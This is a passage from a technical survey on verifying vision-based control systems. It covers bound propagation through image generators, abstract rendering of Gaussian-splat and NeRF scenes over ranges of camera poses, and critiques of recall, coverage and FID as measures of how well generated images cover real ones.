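Sampling only estimates these probabilities. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how to compute a guaranteed bound. The method limits the proof to a box of latent values z, because a bell curve has no limits and a decoder may produce garbage at extreme values that almost never occur. It then uses bound propagation to find a linear function of z that is never below the network's output inside the box. A weighted sum of bell-curve variables also follows a bell curve, so the probability that this function exceeds a limit has an exact formula. Adding the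 probability that z falls outside the box gives an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Suppose an output above zero counts as a failure, and the output is at most 0.3z₁ + 0.4z₂ − 1.5 when both latent values lie between −4 and 4. The sum 0.3z₁ + 0.4z₂ has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it exceeds 1.5 with a probability of 0.135%. At least one latent value falls outside that range with a probability of 0.013%. The failure probability is therefore at most about 0.15%.

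The method also allows another input to take a range of values, and the bound holds for each value in that range. A state-to-image generator has both kinds of input, so the bound could hold for every state in a range, with the probability taken over the latent values. But Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method only on a small network that predicts curves, with three layers of 64 neurons, and not on images.

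### Learning a set of changes from pairs of images

All these definitions take the generator as given. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, ask what a generator must achieve before the set of images it produces is a reasonable substitute for real changes. They start with pairs of images, such as the same scene under two different lamps, and train a conditional variational autoencoder to turn one into the other. The learned perturbation set of an image x is

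S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

where g is the decoder. It contains every version of x that the decoder can draw from a ball of latent values with radius ε.

They define two measures of the set's quality. The necessary subset property requires the set to contain an image close to the real changed image. The share of real pairs for which this holds within a chosen distance is a form of recall. The sufficient likelihood property requires the real changed image to be probable when latent values are drawn at random from the ball.

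Wong and Kolter prove that this kind of autoencoder has both properties if it is trained well enough. Their proof of the necessary subset property relies mainly on an averaging argument. Let E be the average squared error when the decoder rebuilds a changed image from its cloud of latent values, and consider a region that holds 95% of the cloud. At least one point in the region must have an error no greater than E/0.95, because otherwise the average over the whole cloud would exceed E. Training also keeps the cloud close to a standard bell curve, so a ball of limited radius must contain that point.

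The radius in the theorem is

ε = Br + √(K₁ + … + K_k)

Here r is the radius of the ball that contains 95% of a standard bell curve in k dimensions. Each Kᵢ limits how far the cloud departs from the bell curve in one dimension, and B depends on these limits. With perfect training, the radius would shrink to r and the error to zero, but Wong and Kolter note that real autoencoders may never get that close.

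In their experiments, the average error of a random member of the set was about six times that of the best match to the real image for common image corruptions, such as noise and blur, and eight times for changes of lighting. The sets therefore contain good approximations of real changes, which is reassuring, but also many images that are much further from those changes. These images make a proof harder, because the network has to handle every member of the set correctly.

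The theorem applies to image pairs that the autoencoder fits well. For a new scene, one has to measure the errors again, which Wong and Kolter do on separate test images. The method also needs paired images, which are easy to get with a lamp in a room but much harder for a moving car in different weather.

### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

Hanspal and Lomuscio returned to paths between images and found three problems with placing a decoder in front of a network. First, the latent set may not match the intended change, because the encoder may leave out some relevant images and include irrelevant ones. Second, the decoder may fail to produce the change at all, and the network would then wrongly appear insensitive to it in the proof. Third, the verifier has to pass every set through both the decoder and the network.

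They solve the last two problems by attaching the latent space to the middle of the perception network. The early layers F turn an image into features, and the remaining layers T turn the features into an answer. An added invertible layer e converts features into latent values without losing information. The verifier then checks T(e⁻¹(z)) for every z in the chosen set. In testing, the decoder is used only to turn a latent counterexample into a picture.

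They compared the two approaches on a classifier that labels faces as male or female, using 100 paths between a face and its mirror image. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones overall, and lower is better.

| Method | FID | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
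| Deeper decoder | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet18 decoder | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Invertible layer, 32 latents | 114 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Invertible layer, 392 latents | 102 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

With a decoder in front of the classifier, proofs became slower and eventually impossible as the images became more realistic. The invertible layer avoids this trade-off, and it also worked for larger classifiers. For a ResNet18 that recognises traffic signs, 96 of 100 paths passed, at about two seconds each. But the numbers of proofs are not directly comparable across autoencoders, because each has its own latent space and so generates different images between the same two faces.

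The invertible layer also lets a proof apply to real images. Once the verifier has approved a latent set, an engineer can take a new photograph x, compute e(F(x)) and check whether it lies in the set. If it does, the network's answer for that photograph is guaranteed, because e⁻¹ recovers exactly the features that the network computed. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the decoder. A proof over generated images gives no such guarantee, because a photograph is almost never identical to a generated image.

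In practice, however, a path is too thin for this, because a photograph's latent values will almost never lie exactly on it. When Hanspal and Lomuscio rendered objects at intermediate angles, the encodings were near the path between the two extremes but not on it.

The guarantee would become useful if it covered a box around an encoding, since the box could contain encodings of other photographs. With 32 latents, the largest box the method could verify extended only 0.01 in each direction, and verification at that size succeeded for fewer than 10% of the queries. Hanspal and Lomuscio cite Wong and Kolter's theorem in support of such boxes, but the theorem guarantees that a ball captures a real change only if its radius is at least r. For 32 latents and 95% of the bell curve, r is 6.8. The two latent spaces are not the same, but both have roughly the scale of a standard bell curve, so the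 verified boxes are far smaller than the theorem requires.

Counterexamples can also be invalid, because the verifier finds them among the features, and the full network may give the right answer on the image the decoder produces from those features. When the decoded images were run through the full network, only 34% of the counterexamples for faces held up, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short search nearby then found a valid one in nearly every case.

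### Recent work

Such proofs had covered only lines, but by 2025 Parameshwaran and Wang had used eight-dimensional convex regions. They probably succeeded where Hanspal and Lomuscio had failed with boxes because they used fewer latent variables and small images, and because the property they proved allowed a range of steering commands.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends verification to more kinds of generators. ApproxLine and GCert's exact analysis depend on ReLU layers, which keep segments straight. Other functions common in generators, such as the sigmoid, bend segments into curves. The thesis's method starts with rough bounds on these functions and tightens them where a proof needs it. The set of images is defined by a generator that has learned a real-world shift in the data, and the thesis notes that the guarantee can only be as good as that generator.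 When a proof fails, an engineer can use the counterexample to decide which network is at fault. If it is the generator, the counterexample indicates where it needs more training data.

The best tools can now decide nearly all of the cGAN queries that Ladner and colleagues describe. These queries use small boxes with five dimensions, one for the distance to a vehicle and four for latent values. The permitted range for the estimated distance is only slightly wider than the range of requested distances.

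Those proofs, like the experiments on faces, concern whether two networks are consistent with each other. The discriminator, which estimates the distance, was trained alongside the generator. If the generator draws cars slightly too small at 20 metres, the discriminator may have learned to estimate their distance as 20 metres, and the property would still hold. The benchmark is therefore a good test of verifiers but provides little evidence about any perception network in a vehicle.

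### Why a control loop needs boxes

Segments make exact analysis affordable because each neuron can cut a line only once. In d dimensions, n neurons in one layer can cut a box into as many as

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. The distilled taxiing generator has 256 neurons in its first layer and four inputs. That layer can cut a segment into at most 257 pieces, but the limit for a four-dimensional box is about 178 million.

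A closed-loop proof cannot avoid such boxes, because it has to cover every state in a cell together with every point in the latent box. Even a dense grid of line segments would leave gaps, since no finite number of segments can fill a four-dimensional box. Covering those gaps requires a bound on how much the steering command can change between neighbouring segments, and computing that bound is again a problem about boxes.

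Even if the aircraft's initial states lay on a line, the possible states after one step of the control loop would generally fill an area, because each initial state can lead to a range of steering commands, depending on the latent values.

A probability bound for one path cannot replace the missing coverage either. If a network misjudges the distance on at most 0.2% of generated images, the chance of at least one mistake could still be as high as 48% over 238 steps, the length of the longest braking run that Akinwande and colleagues analysed. The 0.2% would also apply only to points chosen evenly along a path, whereas the controller's own actions determine which images it receives next. If those actions lead to states where the network performs poorly, errors will be far more frequent.

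Closed-loop verifiers therefore use convex sets but keep them small. DeepZ proved nothing about paths between handwritten digits, but it worked for the taxiing aircraft because each cell is only 17 centimetres wide and the program could split it further. The average of two runway images taken a few centimetres apart still looks much like a runway if their latent values are also close. Otherwise, the average may again show two faint sets of centreline dashes, so the program has to split the latent box as well as the cell.

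## Can a 3D model of the scene replace the learned generator?

Every generator described so far had to learn perspective from recorded images, for example that a car fills more of the picture as it gets closer. Geometry gives exact formulas for this. With a 3D model of the scene, a program can compute, or render, the image for any camera position and orientation (pose). One can then try to bound every image over a range of poses.

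*Verification of Visual Controllers* (2025) points out that a slight change in camera angle could alter every pixel, so a noise ball around a single image does not suit this task.

### Scenes made of lines and polygons

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) verified a landing controller by modelling the runway as two lines, each 3,000 metres long, set 40 metres apart. Each pixel in the 16-by-16 camera image is 1 if a line crosses it and 0 otherwise.

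An ideal pinhole camera puts a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead at a distance of fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. A ReLU network cannot compute this division exactly, because it can only represent piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore replaced the aircraft's state variables with the image positions of the ends of a runway line, which moves the division out of the network and into the dynamics.

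The network then only has to find the pixels that the line crosses. For each pixel edge, it checks whether the runway line's ends are on opposite sides of the edge and the edge's ends are on opposite sides of the runway line. Two numbers a and b have opposite signs exactly when |a + b| is smaller than |a| + |b|, and |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so ReLU neurons can compare the signs. This takes 68 neurons per pixel per line, or 34,816 for the whole image. All their weights follow from the geometry, so the network needs no training.

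Santa Cruz and Shoukry joined this network to a controller with two layers of 128 neurons and divided the new state space into 4,096 cubes. The verifier took an average of 76 seconds per cube, so all of them would take about 86 hours. The accompanying search through possible trajectories covered only two seconds, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The model also has no image noise and no objects other than the two lines.

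Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extended the approach to flat objects made of polygons, such as runway markings or a stop sign. They use the geometric model to train a network that estimates the camera's pose, and bound its error by

(δ + η)(L_G L_E + 1) + L_E n + ε

Here ε is the largest error on a grid of test poses with spacing η, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image. L_G limits how fast the image can change with the pose, and L_E limits how fast the estimate can change with the image. The bound covers up to n² wrong pixels anywhere in the image, but not a large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting. In tests with a real event-based camera, which records changes in brightness, the estimates for a traffic sign agreed with the bound.

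But the proof has a gap. The generated images are black and white, so a pixel jumps from 0 to 1 when the edge of the sign crosses it, however little the camera has moved. No finite L_G can limit such a jump, so the bound would need a separate allowance for the pixels that may flip. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the landing network cannot reproduce these jumps and therefore cannot match the pinhole camera exactly, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry say it does.

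Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023) work with whole 3D scenes in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. They look for image-invariant regions, where the camera records the same image from every position. Such regions exist because a small movement may not change which surface each pixel shows. The controller gives the same command throughout a region, so one run of the network per region is enough, however large the network is. They tested the method on a simulated drone that follows a road.

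Higher resolution and finer detail make these regions smaller. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the image vary within a region and computes an interval of values for each pixel. The scenes are synthetic triangle meshes, and the method covers changes in the camera's position but not its orientation.

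### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

A real garden is hard to model by hand, but a program can build a 3D model of one from photographs taken at known positions. The program repeatedly renders the model from those positions and adjusts it to make the renderings closer to the photographs.

A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and an opacity. To render a pixel, the program samples points along the line of sight and blends their colours. Gaussian splatting stores the scene as many soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, called Gaussians or splats. Each has a centre, a colour, an opacity and a covariance matrix, which describes its size, shape and orientation. According to *PRIMU* (2025), both methods produce high-quality images, but splats are faster to render and represent the scene more explicitly.

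Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, showed how to bound every image of a splat scene over a range of camera poses. An ordinary renderer computes each pixel in four steps, for a camera at position t with rotation R:

1. It converts each splat's centre m into camera coordinates, R(m − t), and rotates its covariance matrix in the same way.
2. It projects the splat onto the image, which involves dividing by its depth. The result is a flat, blurred spot with centre μ and a 2-by-2 covariance matrix S.
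3. It computes the splat's effective opacity at pixel u, a = o · exp(−½(u − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(u − μ)), where o is the splat's own opacity.
4. It sorts the splats by depth and adds up their colours. Each colour counts in proportion to the splat's effective opacity and to the share of light that the splats in front let through. A splat with effective opacity a lets through 1 − a.

Abstract rendering runs the same steps on a set of poses and produces a lower and an upper limit for each colour channel of every pixel. Ordinary bound propagation can handle most of the operations, but the matrix inverse in step 3 and the sorting in step 4 needed new methods.

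### Inverting an uncertain matrix

Inverting a 2-by-2 matrix means dividing by its determinant, which is the difference between two products. For a long, thin splat, these products are almost equal, so a small change in either has a large effect on the difference. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the products are about 0.111 and 0.103. The matrix entries vary by about 1% or less, but the first entry of its inverse ranges from 37.9 to 51.9.

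Li and colleagues avoid dividing by an uncertain determinant by using a Taylor series. For a single number x near 1,

1/x = 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + …

which needs only addition and multiplication. If x lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the program stops at the eighth power, the missing terms add up to less than a millionth. For a matrix X, the program expands around the matrix X₀ in the middle of the range. With Δ = (X₀ − X)X₀⁻¹, the missing terms after the kth power come to at most

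‖X₀⁻¹‖ · ‖Δ‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖Δ‖)

This works only if ‖Δ‖ is below 1, so the program splits the range of poses until it is. In a small test, the width of the bounds fell from 1.22 with the determinant method to 0.70, close to the 0.66 found by sampling.

Thin splats cause real uncertainty that the series cannot remove, so Li and colleagues also retrained one scene with a penalty on such splats. The image bounds became much tighter. Like distilling the taxiing generator, retraining changes the model of the images to make verification easier.

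### One pixel, two splats

An invented example shows how the steps lose accuracy. A camera points straight at two round white splats, one directly behind the other, against a black background. The nearer splat is 10 metres away and has an opacity of 0.8, and the farther one is 11 metres away and has an opacity of 0.5. Both have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The camera's orientation is fixed, but its position may vary by up to 1 metre forward or back and up to 0.1 metres to either side. How bright can the centre pixel be?

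In step 1, the depth of the nearer splat ranges from 9 to 11 metres. Step 2 divides both its sideways offset and its width by this depth. Step 3 uses only the ratio of the two, so the depth cancels. The offset is at most half a standard deviation, so the effective opacity is at least 0.8 × exp(−0.125) = 0.71. Bounds that treat the offset and the width as independent combine the offset at 9 metres with the width at 11 metres, which reduces the lower limit to 0.66. For the further splat, treating them as independent reduces the lower limit from 0.44 to 0.42.

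Step 4 can lose much more. The further splat has a depth between 10 and 12 metres, so the two depth ranges overlap. A program that sorts by these ranges alone has to allow for either splat being in front. The front and rear opacities could then each be anything from 0.42 to 0.8, and the upper limit on brightness becomes 0.8 + (1 − 0.42) × 0.8 = 1.27, which is brighter than white.

Li and colleagues replace sorting with a comparison of each pair of splats. The share of light that reaches the camera from splat i is the product, over all splats j, of

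1 − aⱼ · Ind(dᵢ − dⱼ)

where d is depth and Ind is 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. Linear bounds express both depths in terms of the same camera position. Their difference is therefore exactly 1 metre throughout the range, and the nearer splat is always in front.

| How the program bounds the pixel | Brightness |
|---|---|
| Depth order unknown | 0.50 to 1.27 |
| Depth order known, terms bounded separately | 0.75 to 0.97 |
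| Depth order known, each opacity used once | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Exact range | 0.84 to 0.90 |

The third row writes the brightness of two white splats as 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), in which each opacity appears only once. A follow-up with the same main title, *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses a similar idea for radiance fields. Its method blends from back to front, so each opacity enters the calculation at only one step. In an example with five points along a line of sight, this narrowed the bounds from 0.78–1.03 to 0.83–0.93, while sampling gave 0.83–0.92.

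Blending from back to front requires a fixed depth order. If the camera moves without turning, the order of the splats is fixed, because t cancels when one depth is subtracted from another. Turning the camera can change the order, so some depth comparisons remain uncertain and the bounds have to cover both outcomes.

### Scene sizes, run times and tightness

Li and colleagues measured tightness by the average gap between the upper and lower colour of a pixel. A gap of 1.73 means that a pixel could be anything from black to white. They compared the computed gap with the gap they found by rendering random poses, which can only be too small. Some of their results were:

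| Scene | Splats | Pixels | Range of poses | Time | Computed gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 72 × 72 | 2 m along one axis | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 72 × 72 | 10 m along one axis | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Toy bulldozer | 56,989 | 80 × 80 | 0.3 radians (17°) | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 160 × 160 | 0.001 radians (0.06°) | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
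| Garden | 524,407 | 100 × 100 | 0.05 units along one axis | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 200 × 200 | 0.002 units along every axis | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The method can process large scenes, but in the larger ones its bounds are either very loose or cover only tiny movements. In the garden scene, the bounds allow the average pixel to vary over almost two thirds of the full range, but sampling found variation over less than a twentieth of it. Li and colleagues attribute most of the looseness to the repeated multiplications in the blending step.

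Splitting the range of poses into more parts reduces the computed gap but takes longer. For the pine trees and a range of 10 metres, using 200 parts instead of 100 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes. Processing more pixels and splats at once cut the time for one test image from 283 to 91 seconds, but raised memory use from 2 to 21 gigabytes.

Abstract rendering was up to about 15 times as fast as the triangle-mesh method of D'Souza's team on the same scenes. Its average gap was similar or slightly larger for the smallest movements and up to about five times as large for bigger ones.

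All these times are long for a closed-loop proof. The taxiing study has 16,384 cells, and bounding the airport images once for each cell, at 20 minutes per range, would take about 5,500 hours before any network is verified. Each cell also covers 0.47 degrees of heading, several times the range in the airport test.

### Certifying perception networks on rendered images

Ji and colleagues passed the computed image bounds to three kinds of perception network. A classifier had to recognise an object as the camera circled it. As the camera moved along a range of positions, a pose estimator had to be within 20% of the true position, and a detector had to find the object with enough confidence. The program split each range into small parts and tried to certify every part.

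| Task and object | Scene model | Correct in samples | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, car | Splats | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 h |
| Classifier, truck | Splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 h |
| Classifier, aeroplane | NeRF | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 h |
| Pose estimator, aeroplane | Splats | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6 h |
| Pose estimator, truck | NeRF | 75.1% | 70.0% | 0.9 h |
| Detector, aeroplane | Splats | 81.5% | 51.4% | 7 h |
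| Detector, truck | NeRF | 100% | 71.0% | 1.1 h |

Some of the uncertified parts contain real failures. For example, the classifier was wrong on most views of the NeRF aeroplane, and tighter bounds could not certify those views. The difference between the two percentages comes from loose bounds and from any failures that the samples missed.

The circles for the classifier have no width, because the camera's distance and height are fixed. For splat scenes, Ji and colleagues still had to divide each circle into 62,832 arcs of about 0.006 degrees. The analysis of the splat aeroplane took 19 hours. If the distance also varied and were split into 100 intervals, the analysis would take about 1,900 hours. A control loop needs proofs over boxes of states, so a proof along a path of camera poses is not enough, just as a proof along a path between two faces is not.

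Ji and colleagues say their image bounds have up to 3% over-approximation error compared with sampling, but that figure can only apply to their best cases. For the pine trees and a range of 2 metres, the computed gap was 0.27 for splats and 0.23 for a radiance field, while the sampled gap was 0.06.

They also acknowledge that the method bounds each pixel separately and ignores correlations between neighbouring pixels. Like a noise ball, the bounds therefore contain images that no camera pose produces, such as a road with two copies of the same lane marking. The perception network has to handle these images too. Verifying a learned generator and a perception network as a single network avoids some of this problem, because linear bounds can express all the pixels in terms of the same state and latent values.

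Li et al. and Ji et al. both leave verifying a control loop to future work, so the closed-loop proofs with geometric models still concern simple runways and synthetic scenes.

### What a reconstructed scene can vary

The inputs to abstract rendering have a clear physical meaning, which a learned generator's latent box often lacks. Each input is a range of poses, given as positions in metres and angles in degrees, which other sensors on a vehicle could check.

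An engineer can also change an object in the scene directly. Li and colleagues let two trees move by 1 metre by varying the centres of their splats, and the bounds accounted for the trees covering different parts of the background. The FiLM design cannot move an object like this. Li and colleagues also varied the trees' colour and opacity. Ji and colleagues varied the hue and saturation of whole radiance fields. When they varied the hue of a drum kit scene, the computed gap was 0.63 and the sampled gap was 0.62.

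These changes are much simpler than a change in lighting or weather. The splats in these tests have fixed colours, which include the light and shadows in the original photographs. Moving a tree therefore leaves its shadow behind, and tinting the scene red does not lengthen the shadows as a real sunset would. Rain and unfamiliar vehicles are missing unless someone adds them.

A learned generator can represent some of this variation if its training data include it, as the colour braking model does for the sun's altitude. Separate reconstructions of the same street at several times of day would not be equivalent, because they don't capture the lighting at times in between.

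Learned generators are also easier to make small. The distilled taxiing generator has about a thousand neurons, while the smallest scene that Ji and colleagues tested has about 35,000 splats. The renderer may have to compare thousands of pairs of splats for a single pixel.

### The error of the reconstruction

Li and colleagues proved that their bounds contain every image the renderer could produce from the splats. The bounds do not cover differences between a rendered image and a photograph, so Ji and colleagues list an accurate reconstruction among their assumptions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls the soundness of using such scenes in place of reality an open question.

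The known errors are substantial. For the airport splats, Ji and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.8 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square pixel error of about 0.11. The learned colour braking model has a similar error, although on different images. The pine tree reconstruction has a smaller error, about 0.03, but it copies a synthetic scene.

If the largest possible error were known, one could widen the limits on every pixel by that amount and prove the property for the photographs as well. But the largest error cannot be inferred from an average, and the airport bounds are already loose without an extra margin. Wilson, Almeida and colleagues write in *Modeling Uncertainty in 3D Gaussian Splatting through Continuous Semantic Splatting* that splatting can fail without warning, which they consider a problem for safety-critical robots.

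Researchers have therefore started to estimate the errors statistically. *QuantileGS* (2026) bounds the colour errors in new views using conformal methods, which measure errors on held-out examples and choose a margin that a new error should exceed only with a small, known probability. The margin is valid only if the new views are comparable to the held-out ones. A controller that steers the vehicle away from the photographed route can break that condition, and even a valid margin would hold only with some probability rather than guarantee a bound for every image.

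## How can one measure whether generated images cover real ones?

A renderer or learned generator can draw the wrong scene even when a verifier bounds its output tightly. Researchers have devised many ways to measure how well generated images match real ones, but most are meant for ranking image generators, and few are suitable for use in a proof.

### Why exact matches are too much to ask

The taxiing generator's images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional pixel space. Such a surface has no volume in that space, just as an infinitely thin sheet has no volume in a room. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows more generally that the images from a generator with fewer inputs than pixels have zero volume in pixel space. For a fixed state, only the two latents vary, so the images form a surface of at most two dimensions.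 If the generator is a ReLU network, this surface is made of flat pieces.

Camera noise alone then rules out exact matches. Suppose a generator reproduces the runway perfectly, but the camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A flat two-dimensional patch of generated images can match the noise in only two of the 128 directions, so the recorded image is typically 0.01 × √126, or about 0.11, away from the nearest generated one.

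Both good and bad generators therefore reproduce practically none of the real images exactly, so a useful measure has to be based on distance.

### The recall metric in the taxiing study

Katz and colleagues looked for the nearest generated image to each recorded one. If y is an image recorded at state x, its distance from the generator is

d(x, y) = min ‖G(x, z) − y‖, over all z in Z

The recall at distance r is the share of recorded images for which d is at most r. Plotting recall against r gives a cumulative curve that rises from 0 to 100%. If five images have distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, recall is 40% at r = 0.1, 80% at r = 0.3 and 100% at r = 0.9. The curve reaches 100% at the distance of the worst-covered image.

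The search keeps the state fixed because the proof pairs every image with a state. An image recorded 3 metres from the centreline might closely resemble one generated for 1 metre, but the proof only covers what the aircraft does if the controller receives the generated image at 1 metre. The search should also stay within the latent box used in the proof, because the verifier didn't check images generated from outside it.

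The metric distinguished the two small generators in the taxiing study. The distilled network had a close match for more of the recorded images than the mode-collapsed one did. This is expected, because a generator that always draws the dashes in the same place has no close match for images in which they are elsewhere.

However, Katz and colleagues measured recall on the training images, so recall on new images could be lower. The distilled generator has only 232,000 parameters, while the 10,000 training images contain 1.28 million pixel values, which limits how much it could have memorised. But a low-dimensional generator can still fit the conditions in its training data better than conditions absent from that data.

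Tests on held-out images were already common elsewhere. *GANs for Biological Image Synthesis* (2017) used them for microscope images of cells and added a useful baseline, the distance from each test image to the nearest training image. A generator that fails to beat this baseline covers new images no better than its training images do. The baseline distance averaged 0.079, while the distance to the nearest image from one of the GANs averaged 0.053.

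### Exact search and gradient search

Finding the nearest generated image is an optimisation problem, and *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how to adapt four kinds of verifiers to solve such problems. One simple way is to use the verifier to check whether any latent value gives an image within a distance r of the recorded one, then lower r if one does and raise it if none does. If each check halves the range of possible distances, ten checks narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. This search is much easier than a proof about a cell because, with the state fixed, only two of the taxiing generator's inputs can vary.

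For larger generators, researchers usually use gradient search. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) starts from some latent values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared difference between the generated image and the real one. Drawing random latent values instead would require exponentially many samples. *VEEGAN* (2017) used the same method to look for mode collapse on small photographs of animals and vehicles.

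Gradient search can miss the nearest image because it stops when no small change improves the match. Suppose a recorded row of 16 pixels has a white dash on pixels 12 and 13, and the search starts with a dash on pixels 3 and 4. Four pixels are wrong. Moving the dash to pixels 5 and 6 still leaves four pixels wrong, so the search stops with the dash on pixels 3 and 4, even though moving it to pixels 12 and 13 would give a perfect match.

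*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) reports that searches through a whole generator quickly get stuck in this way, so the paper searches only the generator's later layers. These layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and possibly others, so the generator cannot produce any image that they cannot.

Such failures can only make the distance look too large, because the generator can produce any image the search finds. Finding one suitable latent value by any method is enough to show that a real image is covered, but showing that an image is *not* covered requires an exact search. An exact search also makes comparisons between generators fairer, because gradient search may get stuck more often in one than in another.

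### Comparing pairs of images

Akinwande and colleagues used root-mean-square error and structural similarity, which are simpler to compute because they only require comparing a recorded image with a single generated one, without searching for the nearest.

This difference can reverse the ranking of two generators. Suppose a pixel is white (1) in half of the images recorded at some state and black (0) in the other half. The first generator always draws it mid-grey, so its error is 0.5. The second can draw either colour, but the test fixes its latent values so that the pixel is white. It is wrong by 1 in half of the images, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.71. If the test instead searches for the nearest image each generator can produce, the error falls to 0 for the second generator and stays at 0.5 for the first.

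### Comparing sets of images

Most research on image generators deals with images that aren't paired with a physical state, so its metrics compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. These metrics usually measure distances between features, the numbers that a large pretrained network computes from each image, because features reflect visual similarity better than pixels do.

The best-known pair of metrics is precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the real data, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the generated data. The standard version of recall draws a ball around each generated image, with a radius equal to the distance to its kth nearest neighbour among the other generated images. A real image counts as covered if it lies in any of these balls.

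The taxiing metric uses the same distance r for every image, whereas these balls are larger where the samples are sparse. Suppose the real images lie at the integers from 0 to 10 on a line. If a generator draws only images 0, 5 and 10, then with k = 1 each ball has radius 5 and recall is 100%, the same as for a generator that draws all eleven images.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reported further faults. For example, recall may fail to show that two identical distributions match, and outliers distort it. The paper proposed coverage, which counts how many of the balls drawn around real images contain a generated image. Its companion metric, density, counts how many of these balls each generated image falls into.

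Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) report in *The Fault in Our Metrics* that these metrics also have problems. They placed five real and five generated points at the corners of two clearly different pentagons, and precision, recall and coverage were all a perfect 1. When they corrupted 5,000 photographs until the damage was easy to see, recall stayed at 1.00. The results also depend heavily on the choice of k. For one generator, recall was 0.44 with k = 1, 0.70 with k = 3 and 0.98 with k = 100.

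They recommend measuring the distance from each real image to its nearest generated sample and averaging the results, which they call Chamfer coverage. This is close to the taxiing metric, but it uses random samples instead of a search and reports an average instead of a curve. To compare the metrics, they replaced the generator with a supply of real photographs. A larger supply should cover the reference images better:

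| Photographs supplied | Recall (higher is better) | Chamfer coverage (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 10.57 | 4.13 |
| 30,000 | 0.49 | 9.90 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 0.50 | 9.56 | 0.85 |

Recall hardly changed, and real photographs scored only about one half on it. FID improved, but it compares only the mean and covariance of the features. A sample of 10,000 photographs, less than 1% of the full collection, was enough to get a score that would be very good for a generator.

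*CADMA* (2026) addresses another weakness, that a few generated images can make many real ones count as covered. It pairs real images with nearby generated ones, using each generated image at most once, and counts the pairs. In four tests with a known answer, its average error was 0.027, compared with 0.213 for recall and 0.209 for coverage. An alternative from *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) had an average error of 0.035.

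A proof, however, doesn't need the pairing, which can even be misleading. A verifier checks every point in the latent box, no matter how often the generator would produce the corresponding image. If a generator rarely produces wet runways, its CADMA score is lower, but the proof still covers them.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) make the broadest criticism in *Position*. They ran six pairs of metrics through simple tests with artificial data, and every metric failed many of them. They conclude that some of these metrics can help to compare generators, but none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, which someone relying on a proof needs to know.

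In one of the failed tests, which is particularly relevant to cameras, two sets of data differed greatly in one dimension but were identical in many others, and every metric had trouble detecting the difference. For metrics based on ordinary distance, Räisä and colleagues suggest that the other dimensions mask it. In road images, a difference of this kind might be a missing lane marking in an otherwise unchanged scene.

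A score also applies only to the trained network it was measured on, not to the method that produced that network. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same generator 25 times with different random choices. Their FID scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, and retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from the same network did. They did not study recall, but it may be no more stable, so it should be measured on the exact weights used in the proof.

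### What a continuous generator cannot represent

Some gaps in coverage follow from the mathematics of generators. The usual kind of neural network is continuous, so a small change in its inputs never makes the image jump. A latent box is connected, meaning that one can move between any two of its points without leaving it. The generated images must therefore also form a connected set.

At the same state, the road ahead may contain a parked car or no car. A generator that can draw both scenes must also draw a series of images between them, such as one with a half-transparent car, even though real images may have no such series. It can avoid these in-between images only by leaving out one of the scenes.

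Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculated how common the images in between must be. Suppose the real images form two equally common groups separated by a distance D, and the generator draws from both equally often. Its latent values follow a standard bell curve, and the image changes by at most L per unit of latent distance. The precision p then satisfies

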